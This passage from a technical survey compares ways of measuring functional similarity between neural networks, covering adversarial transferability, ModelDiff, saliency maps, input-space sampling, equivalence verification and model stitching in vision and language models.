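SAT stands for "similarity by attack transferability", $y$ is the correct class, and $\varepsilon_s$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. If every example fools the other network, the value is $\log 100 \approx 4.61$. Since $A$ and $B$ agree on all the original pictures by construction, the score depends only on how the networks behave near those pictures.

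Hwang and colleagues compared 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The average similarity score over pairs was 2.73, a transfer rate of about 15%. Networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights scored about 4.2, or 68%. When only the training method differed, such as how the training images were varied, the score was 3.27 for one architecture and 3.44 for another (26% and 31%). By this measure, changing the architecture makes networks less similar than changing the seed or the training method does. The broad type of architecture mattered most, and the design of the input layer mattered about as much as the choice of nonlinear function.

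If SAT captures differences that matter on ordinary pictures, averaging the outputs of two dissimilar networks should reduce error more than averaging those of two similar ones. Across all 2,346 pairs, the correlation between SAT and the reduction in error was −0.32. SAT therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, although Hwang and colleagues call the correlation strong.

The score also depends on the attack. A network that resists the attack gets a low SAT even when compared with itself, so a low value can mean robustness instead of dissimilarity. Like error consistency, SAT does not distinguish between different wrong answers. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that the field still lacks consistent and fair ways to compare transfer.

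Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *ModelDiff*, use adversarial examples to find out whether someone built one network from another, for instance in breach of a licence. The two may by then solve different tasks, so their outputs can't be compared directly. ModelDiff instead compares how strongly each network reacts to the same changes:

1. Take a set of normal inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for one of the networks, $f$.
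2. For each $x_i$, search for an altered input $x_i'$ that moves $f$'s output far from its original value. The search also rewards variety among the outputs for the altered inputs.
3. For each network, list the distances between its outputs for the two members of each pair. This list is the decision distance vector, or DDV.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two lists.

In symbols,

$$\text{DDV}_f = (v_1, \dots, v_n), \quad v_i = 1 - \cos\big(f(x_i), f(x_i')\big), \qquad \text{sim}(f,g) = \cos(\text{DDV}_f, \text{DDV}_g).$$

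With three pairs, the lists (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2, 0.9) have a similarity of 0.99, because both networks react strongly to the first and third changes and hardly at all to the second. A network with the list (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) has a similarity of 0.24 to the network with the first list. The networks can have different numbers of classes, since each distance compares two outputs of the same network.

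Li and colleagues tested this on 144 pairs in which one network derived from the other. They counted a result as correct if the pair scored higher than all 71 pairs made by swapping one of its networks for an unrelated one. ModelDiff was correct for 91.7% of the pairs, including every pair whose derived network was retrained for a new task, pruned, stored at lower precision or distilled (trained to reproduce another network's internal features and outputs). All 12 failures involved "stolen" networks, which had a different architecture from the original and learned only from its outputs.

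When Li and colleagues used normal inputs alone, they got only 61% of the usual number of correct results on the 84 directly derived pairs. Even unrelated classifiers treat two cats as similar and a cat and a dog as different, so comparing networks on normal pictures reveals little about where a network came from.

A high ModelDiff score is better evidence that two networks share an origin than that they function similarly. ModelDiff fails to detect a stolen network that imitates its source's answers, but it gives a high score to a flower classifier built from an ImageNet network, although the two perform different tasks.

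### Which pixels a network responds to

The gradients behind these attacks can also serve for a direct comparison. A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel $p$ of an input affects the score of a class $c$, usually as the absolute value of the gradient, $s_f(x)_p = |\partial f_c(x)/\partial x_p|$. Averaging the cosine similarity of two networks' maps over a set of inputs gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(s_f(x_i),\, s_g(x_i)\big).$$

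Gradient-based measures require access to the inside of both networks, as Klabunde and colleagues note. Raw gradients are also noisy and need smoothing, according to Hwang and colleagues.

The absolute value also hides the direction of the response. In the XOR example, away from the folds, the gradient of $f$ is $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$, and the gradient of $g$ is $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$. Both saliency maps are therefore $(1,1)$, and their similarity is 1 even where the networks give opposite answers. With signed gradients, the similarity would be 0.

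Real photographs pose another problem, because features tend to occur together. A picture of a dog usually shows both ears and fur, so a network that relies on ears and one that relies on fur will agree. *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all* (2022) proposes image inversion to separate such features. It starts from a target picture $x$ and a seed picture $s$ from another class. If $h_f$ denotes the activations of $f$ just before its final layer, gradient descent changes the seed to reduce

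$$\frac{\|h_f(s) - h_f(x)\|}{\|h_f(x)\|}.$$

The resulting input should contain the features of the target that $f$ uses, but not those that merely accompany them. If $g$ uses the same features, it should respond to this input as it does to the target. Measured this way, similarity across architectures was much lower than earlier comparisons had suggested, but it rose with robustness to adversarial examples. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports a similar rise when similarity is measured on inputs that one network represents identically.

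Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, checked whether predictions follow the same pattern. They made networks more robust through adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, and compared pairs of networks at several levels of robustness. As robustness rose, the networks' predictions agreed more on inverted pictures from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 but less on ordinary pictures.

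The fall in agreement on ordinary pictures is harder to interpret than the rise. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, and less accurate networks can disagree on more inputs. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich checked that agreement stayed well below the ceiling set by the difference in accuracy between the networks, but that ceiling stays high when both networks lose similar amounts of accuracy. Correcting for chance agreement would show how much of the fall remains.

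### Inputs made to divide two networks

One can also search directly for inputs on which two networks disagree. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes this as a way to decide which of two networks is the better model of human vision. To make such an input, one can choose two classes, $a$ and $b$, and adjust the pixels to maximise

$$\min\{f_a(x),\; g_b(x)\}.$$

The minimum is large only if $f$ assigns high confidence to $a$ and $g$ assigns high confidence to $b$. If people shown the picture name one class, their answer is evidence against at least one of the networks. Both networks and the human observers may classify an ordinary test picture as "cat", in which case the picture doesn't show which network matches people better.

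An input of this kind must be an adversarial example for at least one of the networks, because they classify it differently and cannot both be right. But not every adversarial example is an input of this kind, since both networks may make the same mistake on it. Searching for these inputs requires no correct label, whereas an ordinary attack has to start from an input whose class is known.

Disagreement found by such a search does not show how common disagreement is. The search may find a controversial picture even for two networks that differ on one input in a billion, so the method is better suited to choosing between networks than to measuring their similarity.

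### Sampling the whole input space

To measure how common disagreement is without relying on a dataset, one has to choose another distribution of inputs. Santos, van der Putten and colleagues (2026), in *Rashomon Alignment*, take the simplest one, in which every point of the input space $\mathcal{F}$ is equally likely. Their geometric alignment is the share of the space's volume on which two classifiers pick the same class:

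$$\text{gRA}(f,g) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\int_{\mathcal{F}} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = g(x)]\,dx.$$

In practice, $\mathcal{F}$ is a box that spans the range of each feature in the training data, and gRA is estimated as the share of 1,000 random points in the box on which the classifiers agree. Distributional alignment, or dRA, is their agreement on test data. If the XOR data contain only the four corners, $f$ and $g$ have a dRA of 1 and a gRA of 0.5.

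The main experiment compares pruned and unpruned decision trees, rather than neural networks, on 92 datasets. The correlation between agreement on the test data and agreement across the input space was 0.745, but on several datasets the trees agreed on more than 80% of the test data and less than 30% of the space. In a smaller example, which used artificial data with two features, a neural network and a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) each reached 94% accuracy but agreed on only 45% of the space.

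Santos and colleagues found no dataset with high geometric and low distributional alignment, and argue that models which agree across the whole space must also agree on any sample from it. This is true only if the models agree everywhere. In another of their examples, two classifiers agree on 95% of the space but differ by 12 percentage points in accuracy, so the 5% where they disagree must contain at least 12% of the test data.

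What counts as uniform sampling also depends on the scale used to record each feature. Suppose that two models disagree only for incomes between 10,000 and 20,000, in a range from 1,000 to one million. They disagree on about 1% of the range on a linear scale, but about 10% on a logarithmic scale. Santos and colleagues describe geometric alignment as independent of any data distribution, but it still depends on the scale and range chosen for each feature.

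Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, also samples the input space, but compares hidden units instead of answers. The activation region of a ReLU unit is the set of inputs for which it is active. For two units with regions $R_j$ and $R_k$, the Jaccard distance is the share of their combined volume that only one of them covers:

$$d_J = 1 - \frac{\text{vol}(R_j \cap R_k)}{\text{vol}(R_j \cup R_k)}.$$

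The method approximates the volumes using sampled points. It then pairs each unit in one layer with a unit in the other to minimize the average distance between paired units, and this minimum average is the distance between the layers. Reordering the units or scaling them by positive factors doesn't change it.

Kutomanov compared a single pair of networks, each with 32 hidden units. Both learned to tell whether a point in a plane lies inside an ellipse and reached about 99% accuracy. With 16,000 sampled points, the distance between their hidden layers was 0.156, or 0.170 with a faster approximation. Two of the 32 matched pairs of units had distances above 0.8, so some units had no close counterpart, which the average does not show. Kutomanov interprets the result as relatively high similarity, but without a comparison to untrained layers, it is unclear how much of that similarity comes from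 training.

Despite its name, the metric measures representational similarity, because it leaves out the weights from the hidden units to the output. The networks $2A - 3B + 1$ and $-2A + 3B + 1$ have the same two hidden units, $A$ and $B$, so the distance between them is zero, but their outputs differ for most inputs.

For an engineer who replaces one network with another, disagreement on inputs that never occur, such as random noise, doesn't matter, because users don't send noise and it has no right label. Training also does little to determine a network's outputs on noise, so disagreement there may reveal nothing about what the network has learned from the data.

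Unusual inputs matter more when conditions change after training, as with networks that disagree on new data, or when an attacker chooses the inputs. But uniform sampling is a poor way to find the relevant ones when inputs have many features. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If real pictures used only half the range of each number, they would fill about $10^{-925}$ of the space of possible pictures, and a uniform sample would consist entirely of noise. Adversarial examples are more useful because they stay close to real pictures and usually keep their correct labels. Geometric alignment makes most sense for a table with a few measurements, where almost any combination of values could occur.

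### Proving a limit on the difference

A sample of any size can miss a small region where the networks disagree. A verifier instead tries to prove that $|f(x) - g(x)| \leq \varepsilon$ for every input in a given set, such as a box, by working with whole ranges of values at once.

The small network from the first section is $y = 2A - 3B + 1$, with $A = \max(0, x_1 + 2x_2 - 1)$ and $B = \max(0, 3x_1 - x_2)$. If compression changes the weight 3 inside $B$ to 2.9 and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, bounding each network separately gives an output range of −8 to 5 for the original and −7.7 to 5 for the compressed version. These ranges alone guarantee only that the two outputs differ by at most 13.

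Tracking the difference itself through the layers works much better. The sum that goes into $B$ differs by $0.1x_1$, which is at most 0.1. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so $B$ also differs by at most 0.1. The outgoing weight is −3, so the outputs differ by at most 0.3. The bound is exact here, since the outputs differ by 0.3 at $(1,0)$. In larger networks, the bounds become looser with each layer, and a verifier may have to split the box into smaller ones and repeat the calculation on each.

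An exact method turns the question into an optimisation problem. Both networks receive the same unknown input, and a solver looks for the largest difference between their outputs. If the sum $t$ that enters a ReLU can lie anywhere between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the following conditions describe its output $a$:

$$a \geq 0, \quad a \geq t, \quad a \leq uz, \quad a \leq t - l(1 - z), \quad z \in \{0, 1\}.$$

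These constraints force $a = t$ when $z = 1$ and $a = 0$ when $z = 0$. Once the solver has fixed every $z$, the remaining conditions are linear and easy to handle. If the largest difference is at most $\varepsilon$, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver returns an input where the difference exceeds $\varepsilon$. For the XOR networks, it would return $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, where the difference is 1.

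If no class score differs by more than $\varepsilon$ between two classifiers, they can pick different classes only on inputs where the highest score exceeds the second highest by at most $2\varepsilon$.

The difficulty is that two networks with 32 hidden units each have 64 units in total, and these can be on or off in about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ combinations. With only two inputs, as in Kutomanov's experiment, at most 2,081 of these combinations can occur, because that is the largest number of regions into which 64 lines can divide a plane. All of the combinations can occur when there are 64 or more inputs.

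No known algorithm avoids this growth in every case, because a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let $s_j(x)$ add up the three terms of clause $j$, with $x_i$ for a plain variable and $1 - x_i$ for a negated one, and define

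$$F(x) = \max\Big(0,\; \tfrac12 - \sum_j \max(0,\, 1 - s_j(x)) - \sum_i \min(x_i,\, 1 - x_i)\Big).$$

On inputs between 0 and 1, $\min(x_i, 1 - x_i)$ equals $\max(0, x_i) - \max(0, 2x_i - 1)$, so $F$ is a ReLU network with two hidden layers. If a choice of zeros and ones satisfies every clause, both sums are zero at that input and $F$ is $\tfrac12$. If no such choice exists, rounding any input to zeros and ones leaves some clause unsatisfied. The first sum is then at least 1 minus the total rounding distance, and the second sum equals that distance. The two sums therefore add up to at least 1, so $F$ is zero everywhere.

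Deciding whether $F$ ever differs by more than, say, 0.1 from a network that always outputs zero therefore answers the 3-SAT question. Deciding whether two networks ever differ by more than a set limit is NP-complete, and deciding whether they always stay within it is coNP-complete. These results concern the worst case, and many actual pairs are easier to compare, especially a network and a slightly compressed copy.

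Equivalence checking has mostly been demonstrated on fully connected networks with a few hundred to a few thousand units, often for inputs within small boxes around given inputs. Large image classifiers and language models have far more units, and comparing them still depends on testing selected inputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can hide a difference between two networks so well that no efficient method can find it from queries alone.

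## Model stitching: joining the parts of two networks

The comparisons so far have mostly treated each network as a single function from inputs to outputs. Model stitching tests whether part of one network can replace part of another. It feeds the activations of one network's early layers through a small trained layer into another network's late layers. Many authors also count the result as functional similarity, although it shows how well the parts work together, not whether the two original networks give the same answers.

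### How to stitch two networks

The front model, $f$, supplies the early layers, and the end model, $g$, supplies the late ones. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze all the weights of both networks.
2. Cut $f$ after layer $i$ and $g$ after layer $j$. Keep the first $i$ layers of $f$, written $f_{\leq i}$, and the layers of $g$ after the cut, written $g_{>j}$.
3. Insert a stitching layer $T$ between the two parts.
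4. Train only $T$.
5. Test the composed network and compare it with the end model.

The composed network is

$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\leq i}(x))\big).$$

The small network from the first section shows why $T$ is necessary. For the input $(1,2)$, its hidden units A and B have activations 4 and 1, and its output is 6. The end model is a copy of this network with the two units swapped and A's activation doubled, and it computes the same function. Its output is $-3a_1 + a_2 + 1$, where $a_1$ is the activation of B and $a_2$ is twice that of A. Without $T$, the end model receives the original activations $(4,1)$ and outputs $-12 + 1 + 1 = -10$. The stitching layer $T(a_1, a_2) = (a_2, 2a_1)$ turns $(4,1)$ into $(1,8)$, and the output is 6 again.

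The same thing happens in real networks. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching layers for image classifiers. When Lenc and Vedaldi joined two networks without a stitching layer, the combined network got more than 99% of its answers wrong.

Researchers commonly score the composed network in two ways. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) uses the stitching penalty, the error rate of $h$ minus that of $g$. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) often reports relative accuracy, the accuracy of $h$ divided by that of $g$. If $g$ is right on 92% of inputs and $h$ on 90%, the penalty is 2 percentage points and the relative accuracy is 97.8%.

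Both scores compare only accuracies. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) compares the predictions themselves, by measuring the probability that the composed network and the end model agree.

### Why the stitching layer stays simple

The usual stitching layer is affine, $T(a) = Wa + b$. It can reorder, rescale and mix the activations, so it can correct for the differences that carry no information about the task. A much more powerful layer could learn part of the task itself, so a good result would be weak evidence about the front model.

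An affine layer also adds no depth. If the next layer of $g$ starts by computing $W'a + b'$, then

$$W'(Wa + b) + b' = (W'W)a + (W'b + b'),$$

so one can merge the stitching layer into it. When $f$ and $g$ have the same architecture and the cut is at the same layer, the composed network has that architecture too.

In a convolutional network, the activations of a layer form a grid with several numbers, called channels, at each position. The standard stitching layer is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map to the channels at every position and doesn't mix positions. For 64 channels on a 32×32 grid, it has 4,160 trainable parameters, while an unrestricted affine map would have about 4.3 billion. Transformers process an input as a sequence of tokens (patches, for images), and the stitching layer applies the same map to every token.

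Bansal and colleagues compared this with less restrictive alternatives. Larger convolutions, up to 9×9, barely changed the test error of the composed network. Retraining all the late layers on top of the frozen early ones was too permissive, since it could fail to distinguish trained early layers from random ones.

### Three ways to train it

Researchers have mainly used three training objectives. Two of them use the cross-entropy $\text{CE}(p, q) = -\sum_c q_c \log p_c$, which penalises predictions $p$ that give low probability to the classes favoured by the target $q$. If $y$ is the correct label, written as probability 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the objectives are:

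| Objective | Choose $T$ to minimise |
|---|---|
| Hard label matching | $\mathbb{E}\big[\text{CE}(h(x),\, y)\big]$ |
| Soft label matching | $\mathbb{E}\big[\text{CE}(h(x),\, g(x))\big]$ |
| Direct matching | $\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert T(f_{\leq i}(x)) - g_{\leq j}(x)\rVert^2\big]$ |

If stitching succeeds under hard label matching, the front model's activations contain enough information for the task, in a form that the end model's late layers can use after an affine map. Training does not use the end model's own predictions, so $h$ may be right where $g$ is wrong.

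Soft label matching trains $h$ to reproduce the end model's outputs, including its mistakes and its confidence, so it needs no ground-truth labels. If it succeeds, the late layers can produce nearly the same outputs from the front model's activations as from the end model's, but the activations at the cut may still differ.

Direct matching aligns the activations themselves and ignores the output during training. If the alignment is exact, $h$ and $g$ must give identical outputs. Failure is harder to interpret because direct matching counts errors in reproducing every hidden unit, even one with an outgoing weight of zero. Later layers can also amplify a small mismatch enough to affect the output.

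Csiszárik and colleagues call both label-based objectives "task loss matching" and found that the two gave highly correlated results. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that the two objectives can behave differently and treat them separately. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) describes a further variant, which trains the stitching layer so that the composed network reproduces the outputs of the *front* model.

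### Starting from least squares

For an affine layer, direct matching has an exact solution. Record the front model's activations for $n$ inputs in the rows of a matrix $A$, add a column of ones for the bias, and record the end model's activations in a matrix $B$. The matrix $M$ that minimises $\lVert AM - B\rVert$ is

$$M = A^{\dagger}B,$$

where $A^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the inverse that also exists for matrices that are not square. In a convolutional network, every grid position supplies a row, so a few inputs go a long way. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, needed only 100 images.

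The least-squares solution is also a good starting point for the label-based objectives. Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitching layers between the same pairs of networks from 50 random starts and 50 least-squares starts. Most layers reached similar accuracy, but training from a random start sometimes got stuck at a poor solution, while the least-squares start did consistently well.

Training of the stitching layer can get stuck, so the accuracy of a composed network is a lower bound on what the best stitching layer would achieve. A stitch may therefore fail because the layer was poorly trained, rather than because the networks are incompatible.

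### Stitching networks that differ in seed

Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed in their random starting weights and stitched them at various depths. The networks included an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) at three widths, a 164-layer residual network, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. On CIFAR-10, the stitching penalty was at most about 3 percentage points. Networks trained on separate sets of pictures gave a similar result.

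"Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations" calls two networks "stitching-connected" if they can be stitched at every layer with a low penalty. It conjectures that nearly all pairs of networks trained with the same architecture and data source are stitching-connected. The experiments suggest that ordinary training rarely produces networks whose parts cannot work together, even though a large network could in principle fit its training data in many incompatible ways.

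Csiszárik and colleagues reached a similar conclusion independently, with ten runs for each setting. For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, task loss matching gave nearly the accuracy of the end model at most layers. The lowest relative accuracy was 80%, for a cut after the first convolution. Wider networks stitched better. Direct matching did clearly worse and failed badly at several layers, so the late layers often worked well with activations that were not the closest affine match to their own.

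The trained stitching layers also show how the units of two networks correspond. If each channel in one network had a single counterpart in the other, a 64-channel stitching matrix would need only one nonzero entry per row, and 98.4% of its entries would be zero. When Csiszárik and colleagues pushed entries towards zero during training, the accuracy of direct matching fell sharply at around 80–90% zeros. Task loss matching tolerated more zeros but also lost accuracy as their number grew. The correspondence therefore seems to involve mixing channels as well as reordering and rescaling them.

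### Different data, labels and training methods

In Lenc and Vedaldi's experiments, the end model was AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, trained on ImageNet. On its own it misclassified 43% of the test pictures. The front models were three networks with similar architectures, trained on ImageNet, on Places (a collection of pictures of scenes) or on both. Lenc and Vedaldi trained the stitching layer with ImageNet labels and measured these error rates:

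| Cut after convolutional layer | Front model trained on ImageNet | On Places | On both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

The first two layers are nearly interchangeable whatever their training data, which fits the view that early layers respond to general features such as edges. At the fifth layer, stitching with the Places network lowers accuracy by 22 percentage points. Stitching with the ImageNet network lowers it by 7, so the change of data accounts for at most about two thirds of the 22-point loss.

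Csiszárik and colleagues stitched an ImageNet network into one trained on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Relative accuracy fell only from 99.8% at the earliest cut to 97.0% at the latest. They point out that these figures overstate how well the stitch works, because always giving the more common answer for each attribute already yields 87.6%. The latest cut keeps about 76% of the end model's improvement over that baseline.

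The labels used to train the front model can matter little. Bansal and colleagues trained some front models only to tell animals from objects, and others on CIFAR-10 with 10% or 50% of the labels replaced by random ones. When stitched into a normally trained ten-class network, the first half of these models' layers worked as well as that network's own first half. This was not true when all the labels were random.

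They also used front models trained by self-supervised learning, which learns from pictures without labels. In three such networks, trained with SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, only the final classification layer was trained with labels. Stitching them into a supervised network of the same architecture on ImageNet gave a penalty of up to about 5 percentage points.

### Untrained front models

Bansal and colleagues tested whether the stitching layer was doing the learning itself by using front models with random weights on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The penalty was high when they cut the networks at a late layer, so the stitching layer could not make up for an untrained front model.

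At the earliest layers, however, the untrained networks also had a low penalty. A low penalty there is weak evidence that two trained networks have learned the same features, since random features would do almost as well. Stitching at later layers is more informative, provided the untrained networks have a high penalty at the same depth.

### Why direction matters

Swapping the front and end models can change the result. For example, one network's activations at the cut might be $(x_1, x_2)$ and the other's only the sum $x_1 + x_2$. An affine layer can turn the pair into the sum, but no layer can recover the pair from the sum. More generally, if the front model gives two inputs the same activations, the composed network must give them the same output. Extra information in the front model's activations doesn't cause this problem, because the stitching layer can give it a weight of zero.

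The same reasoning applies to layers at different depths. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so early layers hold information that later ones may discard. A stitch from an early layer to a late one has the information but skips some of the processing, which an affine layer may be unable to replace. A stitch from a late layer to an early one can lack information that the end model normally receives, but it may still score well if the task requires only the class. Balogh and Jelasity warn that task loss matching can make very distant layers look highly similar.

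The direction of stitching also shows which of two networks has the more useful early layers. Bansal and colleagues stitched front models trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures to an end model trained on 10,000. The front model trained on 25,000 improved the end model's accuracy. Early layers from a wider network also improved a narrower one, but early layers from the narrower network did not improve the wider one. Front models that had trained for longer were also more useful to a network taken from halfway through training.

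A better network might have learned features that the weaker network's late layers could not use, so the improvement was not inevitable. More data mostly helped the middle layers. Bansal and colleagues then trained about half of a network's layers, at the beginning and the end, on only 5,000 pictures, froze them and trained the rest on the full set. The network's accuracy came within 2 or 3 percentage points of that from normal training.

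### Good stitches despite dissimilar activations

Stitching can succeed where measures of representational similarity report large differences. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two layers arrange the same inputs relative to each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bansal and colleagues found several conflicts with stitching on CIFAR-10:

| Networks compared | CKA | Stitching result |
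|---|---|---|
| SimCLR and supervised | 0.35 to 0.9, depending on the layer | penalty of at most 3 points |
| Quarter width and double width | as low as 0.7 in early layers | small penalty in early layers |
| Trained on 5,000 and 25,000 pictures | as low as 0 | better network improves the weaker one |

One possible reason is that CKA counts every feature, whether or not later layers use it. Appending 1,000 random numbers to a layer's activations would lower its CKA with the original, but a stitching layer could discard them.

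Csiszárik and colleagues produced such a conflict on purpose. They stitched a network to itself with a layer that initially changed nothing, then trained that layer to lower CKA while keeping the network's predictions accurate. CKA fell below 0.7, with almost no change in accuracy. The average CKA across stitched pairs of separately trained residual networks was 0.92. By this measure, the altered activations were less similar to the network's own than stitched activations from a separately trained network usually are.

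Bansal and colleagues conclude that stitching is the better tool for studying what networks have learned. The conflicts between stitching and CKA show that two networks can work together despite low CKA, but not that they use the same information, since a stitch may also succeed because the test is too lenient.

### Vision transformers

The early experiments used networks trained from scratch on the same dataset as the stitching layer. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two large vision transformers that differ in training data and method, DINOv2 (trained on images alone) and SigLIP2 (trained on images with text). They tested the stitched networks on fMoW, a collection of satellite images.

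With DINOv2 as the front model and a cut after layer 2 of 24, a stitching layer trained on the labels reached 25.1% accuracy. Linear classifiers on top of the unmodified DINOv2 and SigLIP2 reached 46.7% and 53.5%. When Mai and colleagues first trained the stitching layer to reproduce the end model's final features, and then trained it on the labels, accuracy rose to 51.7%. Both methods used the same two networks, so much of the apparent incompatibility came from the difficulty of training a layer so far from the output.

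With a cut after layer 22, the improved training gave 71.8%, more than either linear classifier. The gain could have come from the stitching layer, here a small nonlinear network, adapting to satellite images. To test this, Mai and colleagues inserted the same layer into DINOv2 alone and SigLIP2 alone. The stitched networks did better than these controls at every depth tested, which suggests that DINOv2 and SigLIP2 have complementary strengths.

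### Language models

Two language models can sometimes be joined without a stitching layer. *Represented but misread* (2026) combines lower layers from a base model with upper layers from a further-trained version, and vice versa. Every combination produced fluent text. Unlike the networks in Lenc and Vedaldi's experiment, the two versions start from the same weights, so the order and scale of their units did not develop independently.

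Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used affine layers to join small and large models from the same family, cutting them between about half and four fifths of the way through. They used direct matching in both directions, with a penalty if the two maps did not undo each other. The table gives the next-token prediction loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token (lower is better).

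| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small front, large end | Large front, small end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models' performance as close to that of the original models, which is generous for some pairs. With the small Gemma model in front, the loss is 0.92 higher than for the large model alone, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token is about 2.5 times lower. None of the six combinations performs better than the small model alone, even when the large model supplies the early layers. A better front model did help in Bansal and colleagues' image classifiers, but their stitching layers were trained on the task.

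A more flexible stitching layer may not help much. *BridgeKV* (2026) translates the intermediate results that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stores while reading a text, so that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model can write the answer. With a linear layer, answers to questions about stories scored 64.4 for overlap with reference answers, compared with 64.8 for a standard nonlinear layer. The best design, a linear layer with a small nonlinear correction, reached 67.0.

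Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, also joined models from different families, but kept only the output layer of the second model. They tested the combinations on 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B with the output layer of Llama3-8B answered 68% correctly, compared with 70% for Qwen alone and 58% for Llama alone. Llama with Qwen's output layer scored 48%.

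The direction of stitching matters here mainly because the front model performs nearly all the computation. Gemma3-270M got 22% of the questions right, no better than guessing among four options, but its output layer got 68% right when Qwen supplied the activations. That score mostly reflects Qwen's ability, and we can learn very little from it about what the rest of the Gemma network computes.

For free text, success depended heavily on how similarly the two models split text into tokens. Across 34 pairs, the share of exactly matching tokens correlated at 0.90 with the quality of the output. Front models with fewer than 4 billion parameters gave worse text however well the tokens matched.

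When Gorbett and Jana tried other depths, affine alignment failed almost completely at early and middle layers and worked only at the last one or two. They conclude that the models arrange their outputs in the same way, which is not evidence of shared reasoning. Chen and colleagues partly succeeded at middle layers, but this does not contradict the result, because the models in each of their pairs came from the same family and were trained on the same data.

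## Why a working stitch can overstate similarity

When a composed network performs as well as its end model, this shows only that a simple map can turn the front model's activations into numbers from which the end model's late layers produce the right answers. The two original networks may still reach those answers from different features of the input. Researchers often infer from such a result that the two networks hold similar information. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), for example, reason in *Model Stitching* that two layers which can serve similar purposes must in some sense encode similar information.

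### Colour, shape and random noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched networks that they had trained to use different features. They gave each digit in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, its own background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1, so that a network could classify the pictures by shape or by colour. They trained some networks to use shape by randomising the background colours, so that only shape predicted the label, and others to use colour by training them on plain coloured squares with no digit.

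They then used a colour network as the front model and a shape network as the end model, and trained the stitching layer on pictures in which colour and digit matched. The shape network alone got 97.8% of these pictures right. The composed network got 99.9% right when the cut was before the first residual block (a group of layers), and it also did better than the shape network at every later cut. By the usual standard, the two networks are fully compatible, although one of them was trained on data that contained no digits.

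A colour network might still pass on the shape of a digit without using it, because its early layers process the whole picture. Smith and colleagues ruled this out by training and testing the stitching layer on plain coloured squares with no digits, using an end model trained only on greyscale digits. The composed network gave the digit assigned to each colour with 100% accuracy at every cut, compared with 99.0% for the end model alone on ordinary digits.

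Next they replaced the front model with artificial activations. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, and added noise to each to make 6,000 activations per class. A stitching layer turned these into activations that the shape network classified at least as accurately as it classified pictures.

Smith and colleagues repeated the test with 50-layer residual networks. One end model was trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with altered textures. This forces a network to rely on shape, whereas ordinary ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture. Another end model classified ten bird species from spectrograms, which are pictures of recorded sound. The table gives the accuracy of the composed networks for four of the six cuts.

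| Front and end model | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before final layer | End model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet (ten classes) into birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

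The last column gives each end model's accuracy on its own task, except in the first row, where it gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Exceeding that accuracy on noise means little, because well-separated clusters are much easier to classify than photographs. The more important result is that late layers trained on birdsong can classify photographs once a stitching layer has matched the classes. The one combination that failed at every cut had a weak front model, the Stylized network, which classifies only 56.2% of its own pictures correctly.

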